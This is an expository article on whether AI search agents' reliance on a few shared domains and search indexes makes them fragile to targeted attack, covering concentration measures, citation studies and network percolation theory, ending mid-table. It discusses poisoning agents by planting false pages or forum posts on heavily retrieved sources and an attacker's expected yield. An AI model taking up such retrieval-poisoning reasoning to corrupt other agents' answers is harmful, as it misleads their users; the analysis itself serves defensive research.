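# Reliance of many AI agents on the same few sources, and whether it makes them fragile to targeted attack

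## The claim and the premises it depends on

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that can search, read and act over several steps without a person directing each one. People now use such agents much as they once used search engines. They type a question, and the agent searches the web and returns an answer with links to some of the pages it used. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined about 171,000 conversations donated for research by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The share of answers involving a web search rose over time on all four services.

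If many AI agents' web searches end at the same few sites, someone who altered those sites would alter many answers at once. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) summarizes classical work in network theory, which found that networks with a few hubs, meaning nodes with far more connections than most, tend to survive random failures but break when someone attacks the hubs. Whether web-searching agents are fragile in the same way is hard to settle all at once, because the claim combines several claims, each of which could be false on its own.

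### From a question to an answer

The agent first decides whether to search at all. If it does not search, no web page can mislead it on that occasion. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its model Claude, gives current prices and recent events as reasons to search, and settled facts or creative writing as reasons to answer directly. Services differ widely in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

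If an agent does search, it writes its own queries instead of passing on the user's words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein named CCR8. ChatGPT might first send one search company the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", read the results, and then send another company "CHS-114 conference 2025". The researcher's question didn't mention CHS-114. What the agent has already read affects what it searches for next, so a single page can change the direction of a whole investigation, as Luo, Chen and colleagues point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026).

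Each query goes to a search index, a stored copy of part of the web that can be searched quickly. The index returns a short ranked list of web addresses, and the agent never receives pages ranked below the cutoff. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT's searches returned an average of 14 addresses per query, Claude's and Grok's about 9, and DeepSeek's between 5 and 6. Because the agents often sent several queries per question, a ChatGPT user's question produced about 43 addresses in total and a DeepSeek user's about 14. The results may then be filtered further. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes and runs a small program to filter them, and the model reads only what passes.

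*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the procedure to three actions, which are search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent repeats these two actions until it has a pool of documents D, then stops and writes a report r = f(q, D), where q is the user's question and f is the language model. Using fetched documents to help a language model answer a question is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Ordinary RAG systems fetch documents from a private or curated collection. On the open web, third parties decide the ranking, publishers decide what their pages contain, and the fetched text goes straight into the model's input. Luo and colleagues therefore treat retrieval as the widest boundary between the agent and the outside world.

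Finally, the model writes its answer and cites some of the sources it retrieved. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 13% of the addresses that its searches returned, DeepSeek 34% and Grok under 2%. Answers also draw on uncited pages, so counting citations misses some of what an answer depends on. Depending on the service and the setting, Amani and colleagues traced between 14% and 53% of the claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to pages that the agent had retrieved but not cited.

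### Answers on one side, sources on the other

Imagine a drawing with a dot on the left for every answer that agents give and a dot on the right for every source. A line joins an answer to a source if the agent retrieved that source while working on that answer. Mathematicians call this a bipartite graph, because lines run only between the two sides. The number to watch is a source's reach, the share of all answers that have a line to it. With N answers in total,

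reach(s) = (number of answers joined to s) / N.

A hub in this drawing is a source with unusually large reach.

Concentration is how unequally the lines are spread across the sources. Overlap is how far different agents, or different questions, have lines to the same sources. Either can be high while the other is low. If two agents each find nine tenths of their material on a single website, but not the same website, retrieval is very concentrated and the agents have almost no material in common. If both agents instead read the same thousand pages, each page about equally often, the overlap is complete but no page stands out as a target.

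The drawing is crude because it gives every line the same weight, whether the agent's whole answer depends on the source or the agent only skimmed it. It also has no lines between sources, even though websites often copy each other. That omission makes it unclear what the dots on the right stand for.

### What counts as one source

Suppose a drug company puts out a press release about a new sleeping pill, and ten news sites each run a story that just repeats it. A user asks an agent about the pill, and the agent retrieves all ten stories with one search. The number of sources behind the agent's answer depends on what counts as a source. There are ten if a source is a page or a domain, since each story is on a different website. There is only one if a source is the search index that supplied the stories, or if it is the original document, since everything in the stories comes from the press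 release.

Counting pages and counting domains give the same result in this example, but often they differ. The forum site Reddit is one domain with an enormous number of pages by different people, so it could reach a large share of answers even if no single page reached many. An attacker who posts a comment there changes one page and doesn't control the rest of the domain.

There are few large search indexes. Brave (2026), a browser company that sells access to an index of 40 billion pages, counts three in the West (its own, Google's and Bing's) and notes that Microsoft shut Bing's public interface for developers in August 2025. Brave says it supplies search results to most of the ten leading language models. It is describing its own market, but other sources support parts of its account. Huang, in *The Startup Powering Perplexity, Meta's AI Search*, named Meta, Perplexity, Mistral and Cohere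 among the customers for Brave's index. Google Cloud's documentation page *Web search* states that Claude's queries go to an outside search provider that Anthropic selects. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic Trust Center*, found Brave on Anthropic's list of subcontractors, then asked Claude for facts about pelicans and got exactly the ten results that Brave gave for the same search. Competing products can therefore rely on the same index. Corrupting an index would mean changing what it returns, which is different from planting a false page. None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed covered an attacker who controls a search service.

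The original document is harder to spot, since the agent may never retrieve it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an *evidence root* as the place where a source's support for a claim ultimately comes from, so two articles that republish one press release have the same root. The sleeping-pill case is plausible. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) reports that a near-copy was detected at another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles, and that 165 chains of copies spanned more than ten outlets.

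Whether there is a hub can therefore depend on what counts as a source. The ten stories look like healthy variety when pages are counted, but the only original document is a single press release, which can reach the answer through any of them. A finding that agents rely on a few domains doesn't show whether they rely on a few pages, and an attacker would need different methods in the two cases.

### Five premises and a recommendation

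*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes a "structural bottleneck" in agents that write research reports. For many kinds of question, including medical and financial ones, these agents often rely on surprisingly few pages of user-generated content, such as forum posts. The larger claim, that reliance on a few sources makes the whole population of agents fragile to targeted attack, requires all of the following to be true.

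1. Retrieval is concentrated: a small number of sources accounts for a large share of what agents retrieve.
2. Different agents share the same heavily used sources.
3. An attacker can corrupt those sources at moderate cost.
4. Corrupted content passes from the retrieved material into the answers.
5. The resulting errors coincide, so agents do not correct each other.

If each agent relies on a few sources, but those sources differ between agents, a corrupted source harms only the users of one product. That is still bad for those users, but it is ordinary web manipulation, not a weakness of the whole population of agents. Heavy use alone doesn't make a source a weakness either, because a popular page may have editors who remove false content within minutes. The effort needed to corrupt a source therefore has to be weighed against the number of answers it reaches. A false page can also be retrieved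 without doing harm, if the model ignores it or finds better evidence alongside it.

A rough formula ties most of this together. If an attacker corrupts source s, the expected number of corrupted answers is

N × reach(s) × p(s),

where p(s) is the chance that the false content, once the agent has retrieved it, gets into the answer. Take a million answers, a reach of 2% and a p of 0.3 (invented numbers), and 6,000 answers go wrong. The attacker can compare that yield with the cost of the attack.

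The formula doesn't account for whether the errors coincide. If 6,000 answers were wrong in different ways, anyone who compared them would soon notice, but if they all repeat one falsehood, comparing them makes it look confirmed. Correction then has to come from agents that took up the same question and either never retrieved the corrupted source or gave it no weight. The number of such agents depends on the question, because a page that reaches a tiny share of all answers can still reach nearly every answer on one obscure topic.

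The practical claim that spreading retrieval over more sources is worthwhile needs its own argument, because it could be false even if all five premises hold. The extra sources may be less accurate than the hubs. They may also copy the same original document, in which case the agent gains nothing from the extra reading. Guarding the hubs better might also be easier than avoiding them.

### Sharing a model and sharing sources

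The risk from shared sources is easily confused with the risk from shared models, because both are described in terms of critical nodes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact, covers shared models under "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures". Training a leading model costs so much that only well-funded organisations can do it, so many agents will probably run on a small number of similar models. In network terms, this is a "highly non-uniform degree distribution", meaning that a few models have very many agents connected to them. A bias or security hole in one such model can then appear in all the agents that run on it. The paper adds that training models on overlapping data or on other models' output could make this worse. Its remedies include diversifying the models, monitoring agents for correlated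 behaviour and strengthening the security of the most important systems. The passage does not deal with the web pages that agents read.

Earlier work discusses the worry about shared models as *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that such a group can make worse decisions overall even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone, and even without a shock or attack. Bommasani, Creel and Kumar (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components give more uniform outcomes, to the point where the same people lose out everywhere. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more uniform, while sharing a model gave mixed results. Raghavan later took a more sceptical view in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden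 and Raghavan, 2026), which concludes that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics have supposed, and that a quick analogy with agriculture should not convince anyone otherwise.

Sharing a model is common. Almost all the systems in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. But an agent's model does not necessarily determine which search index it uses, so agents on rival models can rely on the same index. A flaw in a model can affect answers that involve no search, and it lasts until the developer changes the model. A false page affects only the answers that draw on it, but an attacker can plant it without access to any model. Moving half the agents to a different model would not help if the new model retrieved and repeated the same page. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a shared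 model family and a shared retrieval corpus as separate reasons why three agents may provide much less independent information than the number of messages suggests.

However, models from different companies can favor the same sources. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eleven models from three vendors chose up to ten papers to cite from random panels of thirty. The panels showed real titles and abstracts, but the author names were invented and citation counts were left out. The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 15.6% under random choice. Models from different vendors agreed with each other nearly as much as models from the same vendor did. Eight human experts who chose from the same panels showed no comparable shared preference.

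## How concentrated and how shared the agents' sources are

Since 2025, several research teams have counted which sources AI search services link to in their answers. These counts are relevant to premises 1 and 2, that a few sources account for much of what agents retrieve and that different agents share those sources. The published results appear to contradict each other, partly because the teams used different measures.

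### The measures

Suppose an agent answers some questions about hiking boots and cites ten pages from four domains. Six are threads on one forum, two are articles in an outdoor magazine, one is from a shop and one is from a manufacturer.

The *top-k share* is the fraction of citations that go to the k most cited sources. If source i receives x_i of the X citations, its share is s_i = x_i / X. With the sources ranked from most to least cited,

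top-k share = s_1 + s_2 + … + s_k.

The forum alone gives a top-1 share of 60%.

The *Gini index*, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 if every source receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single source receives nearly all of them. It adds up the gaps between all pairs of sources. With n sources that receive x̄ citations on average,

G = (sum of |x_i − x_j| over all i and j) / (2n²x̄).

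For the boots, the gaps add up to 32, counting each pair in both orders, so G = 32 / (2 × 4² × 2.5) = 0.40.

The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, comes from the study of monopolies and is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n².

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) equals the chance that two citations, each drawn at random from the full set, lead to the same source. Here it is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. Many authors multiply the index by 10,000, which would give 4,200. The inverse, 1/HHI, is the "effective number" of sources, meaning the number of equally cited sources that would give the same HHI. The agent cited four domains, but the effective number is about 2.4.

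The ten citations are not concentrated when counted by page, however, because each went to a different page.

| | By domain (6, 2, 1, 1) | By page (ten pages, one citation each) | By domain, with half as many citations (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Gini index | 0.40 | 0 | 0.27 |
| HHI | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Effective number | 2.4 | 10 | 2.3 |

The last column of the table is important for interpreting the studies below. If the agent cites half as many pages and the forum keeps its 60%, the top-1 share and the effective number barely change, but the Gini index falls from 0.40 to 0.27. A service that cites few pages can therefore have a low Gini index and still depend just as heavily on the source it cites most.

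For overlap, the usual measure is the *Jaccard index*. For two sets of sources A and B,

J(A, B) = (number of sources in both) / (number of sources in either).

If a second agent also cites four domains but shares only the forum and the magazine with the first, the two agents have two of six domains in common, and J = 0.33. The index looks low given that each agent shares half its list with the other.

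### How far a few domains dominate

The widest comparison of services so far is *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues put 120 questions to ten services, four from the English-language web and six from the Chinese-language web. The questions, about half in each language, asked for product recommendations, technical facts, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The 20 most cited domains received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, with the other eight services in between.

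How concentrated the citations are varies widely between services. A fifth of Wenxin's citations went to a single domain, Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by Baidu, which also makes Wenxin. On ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity, the most cited domain got less than 4%. The concentration also appears within each kind of question, so it isn't just a result of mixing them. For the median service, the top 20 domains got 30.7% of citations on news questions and 46.8% on product questions.

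A source's share of citations understates the share of answers it appears in, because most answers contain several citations. ChatGPT gave 12.6 citations per question on average, and 3.2% of them went to Wikipedia, the site it cited most. That is about 48 citations over 120 questions, so Wikipedia appeared in 40% of answers if none cited it more than once. Repeated citations within an answer would lower that figure, but a domain with a 3% share of citations can still appear in a large minority of answers.

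Other surveys also found that a few sources are cited often and a great many are cited rarely. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions written by real people about politics, health and the environment. They mainly wanted to find out how many of the cited pages were AI-generated (about 16%), but they also measured concentration. The 25 most cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, and the Gini index over all four services was 0.68. Of the 7,675 domains, 59.1% received only one citation. Within the top 25, government websites received a third of the citations, Wikipedia 15.2%, and Reddit and YouTube together 8.8%.

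Questions about companies give a similar result. In *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) counted 131,514 citations in AI answers about 66 brands, mostly from Nordic, Baltic and Central European countries. About 18% of the cited domains accounted for 80% of the citations. That 18% is 3,863 websites, which is a lot to attack, and the most cited of them, Wikipedia, had only 4.4% of the citations. The percentage also depends on what counts as a source. When Żatuchin treated subdomains as separate sources, so that the Polish and Finnish Wikipedias no longer counted as one, 21% of the sources accounted for 80% of the citations.

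None of these figures shows that a few *pages* dominate. The citations that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected went to 26,266 different pages, more than three per domain. Liu and colleagues checked which heavily cited domains let ordinary users publish, and found that on average 8.2 of a service's top ten domains did. Such domains contain many pages written by many people. One page may still come up repeatedly across closely related questions, but we can't tell that from domain counts.

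### News, where concentration is greatest

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analyzed 366,087 citations from conversations on a website where people compare AI search systems side by side. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets, and the following figures cover only those. Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and the Associated Press received 12.2%, while the 20 outlets these models cited most accounted for 67.3%. The top-20 share was 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's.

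The British think tank IPPR found even heavier reliance on single outlets when it put 100 news questions to four AI tools in late 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*). On average, 34% of a tool's links to journalism went to one outlet. The BBC received 41% of the news links in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The Guardian was the most cited outlet in both Gemini (37%) and ChatGPT (27%).

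Nielsen, in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms*, used IPPR's shares for the top ten outlets to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration for each tool. One outlet's 41% share in AI Overviews contributes 0.41² = 0.17 to the index by itself, so the effective number of news sources there (1/HHI) is at most six. Nielsen compared the results with British tracking data from 2017, which Nielsen and Fletcher (2022) had analyzed in *Concentration of online news traffic and publishers' reliance on platform referrals*. In that data, people who went directly to news sites concentrated on fewer outlets than people who arrived through search engines or social media. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of these routes. Nielsen warns that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the 2017 data tracks what people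 read, while the AI figures come from test questions written by another AI model.

Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, compared AI services with ordinary search using estimates of how many visitors each sent to 8,082 news and media domains in 2025. On the 10,000-point scale, the HHI was 57 for ordinary search, 166 for Grok and 475 for Perplexity, with the other AI services in between. The effective number of outlets was therefore about 175 for search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity. Concentration was much lower than in IPPR's test, which is unsurprising because traffic from all sorts of readers and topics spreads over more outlets than 100 British news questions do. Visits also depend on which links people click, and a reader who never clicks can still absorb a false claim from the answer.

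### A large study that points the other way

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and through Google and Bing. The queries included trending US search terms from the summer of 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. All six AI engines had a lower Gini index, a measure of concentration, than Google or Bing. Of all the domains in the results, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' citations.

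This is consistent with the finding that AI citations are concentrated. Google's and Bing's results are also concentrated, so a service can spread its citations a little more evenly than Google and still send a large part of them to a few domains.

The difference in evenness between the AI engines and the search engines may also be smaller than it looks. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical test, only Gemini and Grok differed from both Google and Bing. ChatGPT differed only from Google, and Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode differed from neither. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok also have the fewest citations in the data. Grok had 62,420, with none at all in 82% of its responses, while Copilot had over a million. We would expect this pattern if small samples were lowering the Gini index, as in the boots example. The test resampled the queries but didn't give every engine the same number of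 citations, so it can't rule this out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that low citation counts contribute to the result for Gemini and Grok.

The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In Yang's data, Google's models relied more on their top 20 news outlets than Perplexity's did (31.9% against 28.5%), yet Perplexity had the higher Gini index (0.77 against 0.69). Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets to Google's 881, and many of the additional ones appeared only once or twice, which raised its Gini index. The top-k share and the HHI are more informative about whether there are hubs to attack, because both depend mostly on the biggest sources, while the Gini index depends heavily on how many rarely cited sources are in the data.

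An AI engine's response in this study cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains on average, while a page of ordinary search results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains. So the AI engines may spread their citations more widely over thousands of questions and still base each answer on fewer sources. In the formula from the previous section, wider spreading lowers the reach of a typical source. Having fewer sources per answer could raise p(s), the chance that a false page is believed once retrieved, because there are fewer other pages to contradict it.

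Researchers led from Copenhagen collected around 70 million claims from 27 language models on 155 topics. Even the model with the most varied output gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). The study measured claims rather than sources, so it doesn't show how concentrated retrieval is, but it suggests that a longer list of websites doesn't necessarily make what people read more varied.

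### Citations are not retrieval, and test questions are not traffic

Nearly all of these surveys count citations, but premise 1 is about what agents retrieve. ChatGPT cites only about 13% of the addresses its searches return, so citations miss most of what it retrieves. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, the pages that agents cited also came from more popular websites than the pages they retrieved. Counting citations can therefore make retrieval look more dependent on big websites than it is, and leave out many smaller sources that the agent read and may have used.

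Those conversations are the best evidence available on retrieval itself, because the logs contain the full search results and the questions came from people's ordinary use. Ten domains supplied 21.3% of the results returned to ChatGPT and 32.3% of those returned to Grok. This concentration in retrieval is comparable to what the citation surveys found for the less concentrated services.

Measured concentration varies with the test to a slightly alarming degree. When Amani and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts to OpenAI's model through its developer interface, the top ten domains supplied 47.8% of the results, more than twice the figure from real use. For Grok the two figures were close. OpenAI's model had searched for only 140 of the prompts, so a few subjects may have weighed heavily in the total. Still, even a carefully balanced set of test questions can give a very poor estimate of what millions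 of users get. Liu and colleagues say outright that they don't claim their mix of questions matches real traffic. The people who donated their conversations may not be typical users either.

Premise 1 holds moderately for domains. A few domains receive a large share of what most services retrieve and cite, and the share is very large on some Chinese services and in news. On general English-language services, though, the largest domain usually receives a few percent of citations, so these services are far from depending on one or two sites. The surveys give little support to the premise for individual pages.

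### Whether different agents share the same sources

The evidence for premise 2, that different services share the same sources, is weaker. Liu and colleagues compared the top 20 domains of every pair of services and found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.201, or six or seven shared domains out of 20. The mean fell to 0.161 for the top 50, so the lists differ more beyond the most popular sites. Pairs of one Chinese and one English-language service overlapped less than average.

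Ownership explains some of the divergence. Domains owned by Baidu, Wenxin's parent company, received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other services. Doubao's citations were skewed almost as strongly toward domains owned by its parent, ByteDance, which also owns TikTok. Only Wenxin cited Baijiahao, the clearest hub in the survey.

The agents' sources differ just as sharply in logs of real searches. Amani and colleagues found Reddit and YouTube at the top of the results returned to ChatGPT and Grok, but absent from those returned to Claude. Someone who planted false posts on Reddit would have reached many ChatGPT users through search results, but no Claude users. The Chinese social network Xiaohongshu was prominent in DeepSeek's results and absent from the other agents' results.

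Licensing deals and crawler blocking also affect which sources agents cite. In IPPR's test, the BBC was the most cited news source in Google's AI Overviews and in Perplexity, but it didn't appear in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. The BBC blocks AI companies' crawlers, but Tobitt explains that publishers can't opt out of AI Overviews without hurting their position in ordinary Google search. The Guardian, which ChatGPT cited most, has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Arrangements like these can change quickly, and the most cited sources can change with them.

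Although the agents' sources are generally separate, some match more closely. Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten domains, for a Jaccard index of 0.67. Models from the same company are closer still. Yang compared models by the cosine similarity of their news citations, which is 1 if two models divide their citations among outlets in the same proportions and 0 if they have no outlet in common. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99 with each other, while models from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. A company's models therefore use news sources much like a single agent, even where users think they are choosing between models.

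A few sites are cited on both sides of the divide. SMZDM, a Chinese shopping-advice site, was the only domain that Liu and colleagues mention as cited by all ten services, but its 268 citations were under 2% of the total. Reddit had more than twice as many, from only four services. The survey found no source that every service cited heavily, which would have been the best candidate for a hub of the entire population.

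The four services often cited the same websites but rarely the same pages. In the data of Allaham and Diakopoulos, they cited 10,453, 6,007, 5,636 and 5,168 different pages, which add up to 27,264. The combined data contains 26,266 different pages, which is 998 fewer, so at most 998 pages, or fewer than 4%, were cited by more than one service. The same subtraction for domains gives a difference of 3,694 out of 7,675, which means that between a sixth and a half of the domains were shared. The true overlap between pages may be larger than 4%, because services can add their own tracking tags to a link, which makes one page look like two. But the gap between pages and domains is so wide that tags are unlikely to account for all of it.

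Low overlap among sources in general doesn't guarantee low overlap among the harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues checked roughly 125,000 domains with a set of security scanners, which flagged 439 as malicious. When two search engines both returned flagged domains for the same query, they tended to return the same ones, with an average Jaccard index above 0.5 for 85% of the engine pairs. This evidence is limited, though, because such responses usually contained only one or two flagged domains, so a single match was enough to produce a high score, and the comparison included ordinary Google and Bing.

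The averages also give every service equal weight, but a domain's reach depends on how many people use the services that cite it. If most people used one service, the domains it cited most would have a large reach across all answers, even if the smaller services rarely cited them. None of the surveys weights its results by the number of people who use each service.

### Shared search indexes

Agents that cite different websites may still have found them through the same search index. Brave counts only three large Western indexes, and access to two of them has become harder to buy. Kagi, which sells an ad-free search engine, says that Bing has closed its interface for developers and Google offers no public one, so Kagi buys copies of search results from third parties, "like many others". According to Kagi, these suppliers list Nvidia, Samsung and Google's own research arm, DeepMind, among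 their customers. Brave notes that Google has since taken legal action against one such supplier, SerpApi.

Agents can share a source without it being obvious, because two agents may pay different suppliers and receive results from the same index. Brave's *The best web search APIs for AI in 2026* says that many other suppliers rely on Brave's index, and a Brave executive told MediaPost about the "many, many" AI agents that cannot or do not use Google or Bing. Brave has a commercial interest in this claim and gives no figures for how many agents are involved. Kagi's account is more useful because Kagi is complaining about its own dependence and has no index of that size to sell.

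A shared index does not reliably lead to shared sources. Zhang and colleagues found that Google's search engine, AI Mode and Gemini, all products of one company, differed from each other in at least 30% of their domains. This is probably because an AI engine breaks the user's question into its own queries, and different queries return different pages even from the same index. The filters and agreements that distinguish Gemini from AI Overviews also contribute to the differences.

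Agents can also cite similar domains without sharing a search index. Grok reportedly uses no outside search provider, but in the survey by Liu and colleagues, its top ten domains and those of Google's AI search were more alike than any other pair's. Separate indexes can rank the same popular websites highly. ChatGPT, which Zhang and colleagues believe relies on Bing, returned about 12% of the domains on Google's first page for the same query but only 4% of those on Bing's. Citation lists therefore appear to be a poor way to tell which agents share an index.

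This leaves a gap in the evidence on premise 2. At the level of domains, agents appear to fall into several groups, divided by company and by language, each with its own favorite websites, and no website is a hub for all of them. At the level of search indexes, two or three hubs may serve nearly all agents in the West, but the evidence comes mostly from companies that sell search results, and nobody has published the share of agents' queries that each index answers. An attacker would gain something from a shared index even without controlling it, because a page that ranks highly there is available to every agent whose search draws on it. Whether those agents receive the page depends on how similar their queries are, and none of these studies measured how often agents with the same question send similar queries to the same index.

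## Why networks with hubs survive accidents and fail under attack

The idea that hubs make a network fragile comes from physicists who studied the Internet and the web around 2000. They asked how many nodes a network can lose before the rest can no longer reach each other. The answer depends heavily on how unequally the links are distributed among the nodes.

A node's *degree* k is its number of links. The *degree distribution* gives the share p_k of nodes with degree k. If links join pairs of nodes at random, the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, and nearly every node has a degree close to the average. With an average of 4, fewer than one node in a billion has 22 links. In a *scale-free* network, the degrees instead follow a power law, with p_k proportional to k^(−α) and α usually between 2 and 3. If α is 2.5, nodes with twice the degree are only about six times rarer, so a large network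 has a few nodes with very high degrees, called hubs.

A *component* is a set of nodes that can all reach each other along links. A *giant component* is one that contains a fixed share of all nodes, however large the network grows. As nodes are removed, the giant component shrinks and eventually breaks into small pieces. The fraction of nodes that must be removed before this happens is the *percolation threshold*, a term from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered gaps in a material block every path through it. The review *The structure and function of complex networks* calls the largest component's share of nodes perhaps the simplest indicator of resilience.

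### The experiment

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the number of links per node followed a Poisson distribution, so few nodes had many more than the average of four. The other grew node by node, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a power-law distribution, in which a few nodes become hubs. The paper then simulated accidents by deleting nodes at random, and attacks by deleting the most-linked nodes first.

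They measured each network's diameter, which they defined as the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, the diameter did not change when a random 5% of the nodes failed, but it doubled when the 5% with the most links were removed. In the Poisson network, it rose steadily as nodes were removed, and it made little difference whether they were chosen at random or for their number of links. A drawing in the paper suggests why. It shows one network of each type, both with 130 nodes and 215 links. The five best-connected nodes link directly to 27% of the nodes in the Poisson network and to more than 60% in the scale-free one.

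Real networks behaved like the scale-free model. On a map of 6,209 of the separately run networks that make up the Internet, removing a random 2.5% left the diameter unchanged, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The map fell apart once about 3% had been removed in that order. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart when the 6.7% with the most outgoing links were removed.

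The diameter is an awkward measure once a network breaks into pieces, because there is no path between nodes in different pieces. Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, in *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, illustrate this with two networks of five nodes. One is connected, with an average path of 1.3 steps. The other has three nodes all linked to each other and two isolated nodes. If we measure only the cluster of three, the average path is 1 step, and the broken network looks better connected than the whole one. They averaged 1/distance over all pairs instead, counting unreachable pairs as zero, which gives 0.85 for the connected network and 0.30 for the broken one. They still found the contrast between accidents and attacks with this measure.

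### The condition for a giant component

The threshold can be calculated from the degree distribution alone if links join nodes at random and small loops are rare enough to ignore. Cohen, Erez and colleagues calculated it for accidents in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, and noted that Molloy and Reed had found the underlying condition earlier by a different method.

Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. You are more likely to arrive at a hub than at an ordinary node, because more links end there. The chance of arriving at a node with degree k is k·p_k/⟨k⟩, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree. That node has k − 1 other links to follow. The average number of onward links, called the branching factor, is therefore

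B = sum over k of (k − 1)·k·p_k/⟨k⟩ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1,

where ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees. If B is above 1, each step opens up more links than the last and the exploration can keep growing, so there is a giant component. If B is below 1, the exploration soon dies out. With κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, the condition for a giant component is

κ > 2.

Now delete a random fraction f of the nodes. Each onward link still leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − f, so the branching factor falls to (1 − f)(κ − 1). Setting this equal to 1 gives the threshold for random failure,

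f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1),

where κ is the value in the intact network.

Squaring gives hubs so much weight that a few of them can make κ very large. In a power-law network with α below 3, κ keeps growing as the network grows, and the threshold approaches 100%. For α = 2.5, which was the usual estimate for the Internet, κ is roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100, and accidents would have to destroy about 99% of the nodes to break up the network.

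### Networks with the same average degree

Suppose two networks each have an average degree of 4. The first has Poisson degrees, so ⟨k²⟩ = 4² + 4 = 20 and κ = 20/4 = 5. Its threshold for random failure is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 75%.

In the second network, 90% of the nodes have degree 2 and 10% have degree 22. The average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4, as before, but the average squared degree is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52. So κ = 13, and the threshold is 1 − 1/12, or about 92%. This network can survive more accidents than the Poisson one.

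Removing only the hubs, a tenth of the nodes, is enough to destroy the giant component. The hubs held 2.2/4 = 55% of the link ends, so a link from a surviving node has a 45% chance of leading to another survivor. Every survivor originally had two links, so arriving along one leaves one to follow onward. The branching factor is therefore 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, far below the threshold of 1 for a giant component.

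Cohen, Erez and colleagues applied the same reasoning to power laws in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*. Attacking the hubs removes the nodes that made κ large and also cuts links belonging to the nodes that remain. With α = 2.5, the top 1% of nodes hold about 22% of all link ends and the top 5% hold about 37%. The team also found that paths become much longer before the network breaks, so communication can become very inefficient while the network is still connected. Near the threshold, the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of connected nodes, whereas in a healthy random network it grows only with the logarithm.

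It would be easy to conclude that hubs always make a network fragile, but a third network shows otherwise. Suppose that 90% of the nodes have degree 3 and 10% have degree 13, so that the average is 4 again. If all the hubs disappear, 67.5% of the remaining nodes' links still lead to survivors, and each survivor offers two onward links. The branching factor is 0.675 × 2 = 1.35, so a giant component remains. The same formulas give the thresholds for all three networks:

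| Network (average degree 4) | κ | Random failures needed | Best-connected nodes an attacker must remove | Links lost in that attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5 | 75% | 36% | 80% |
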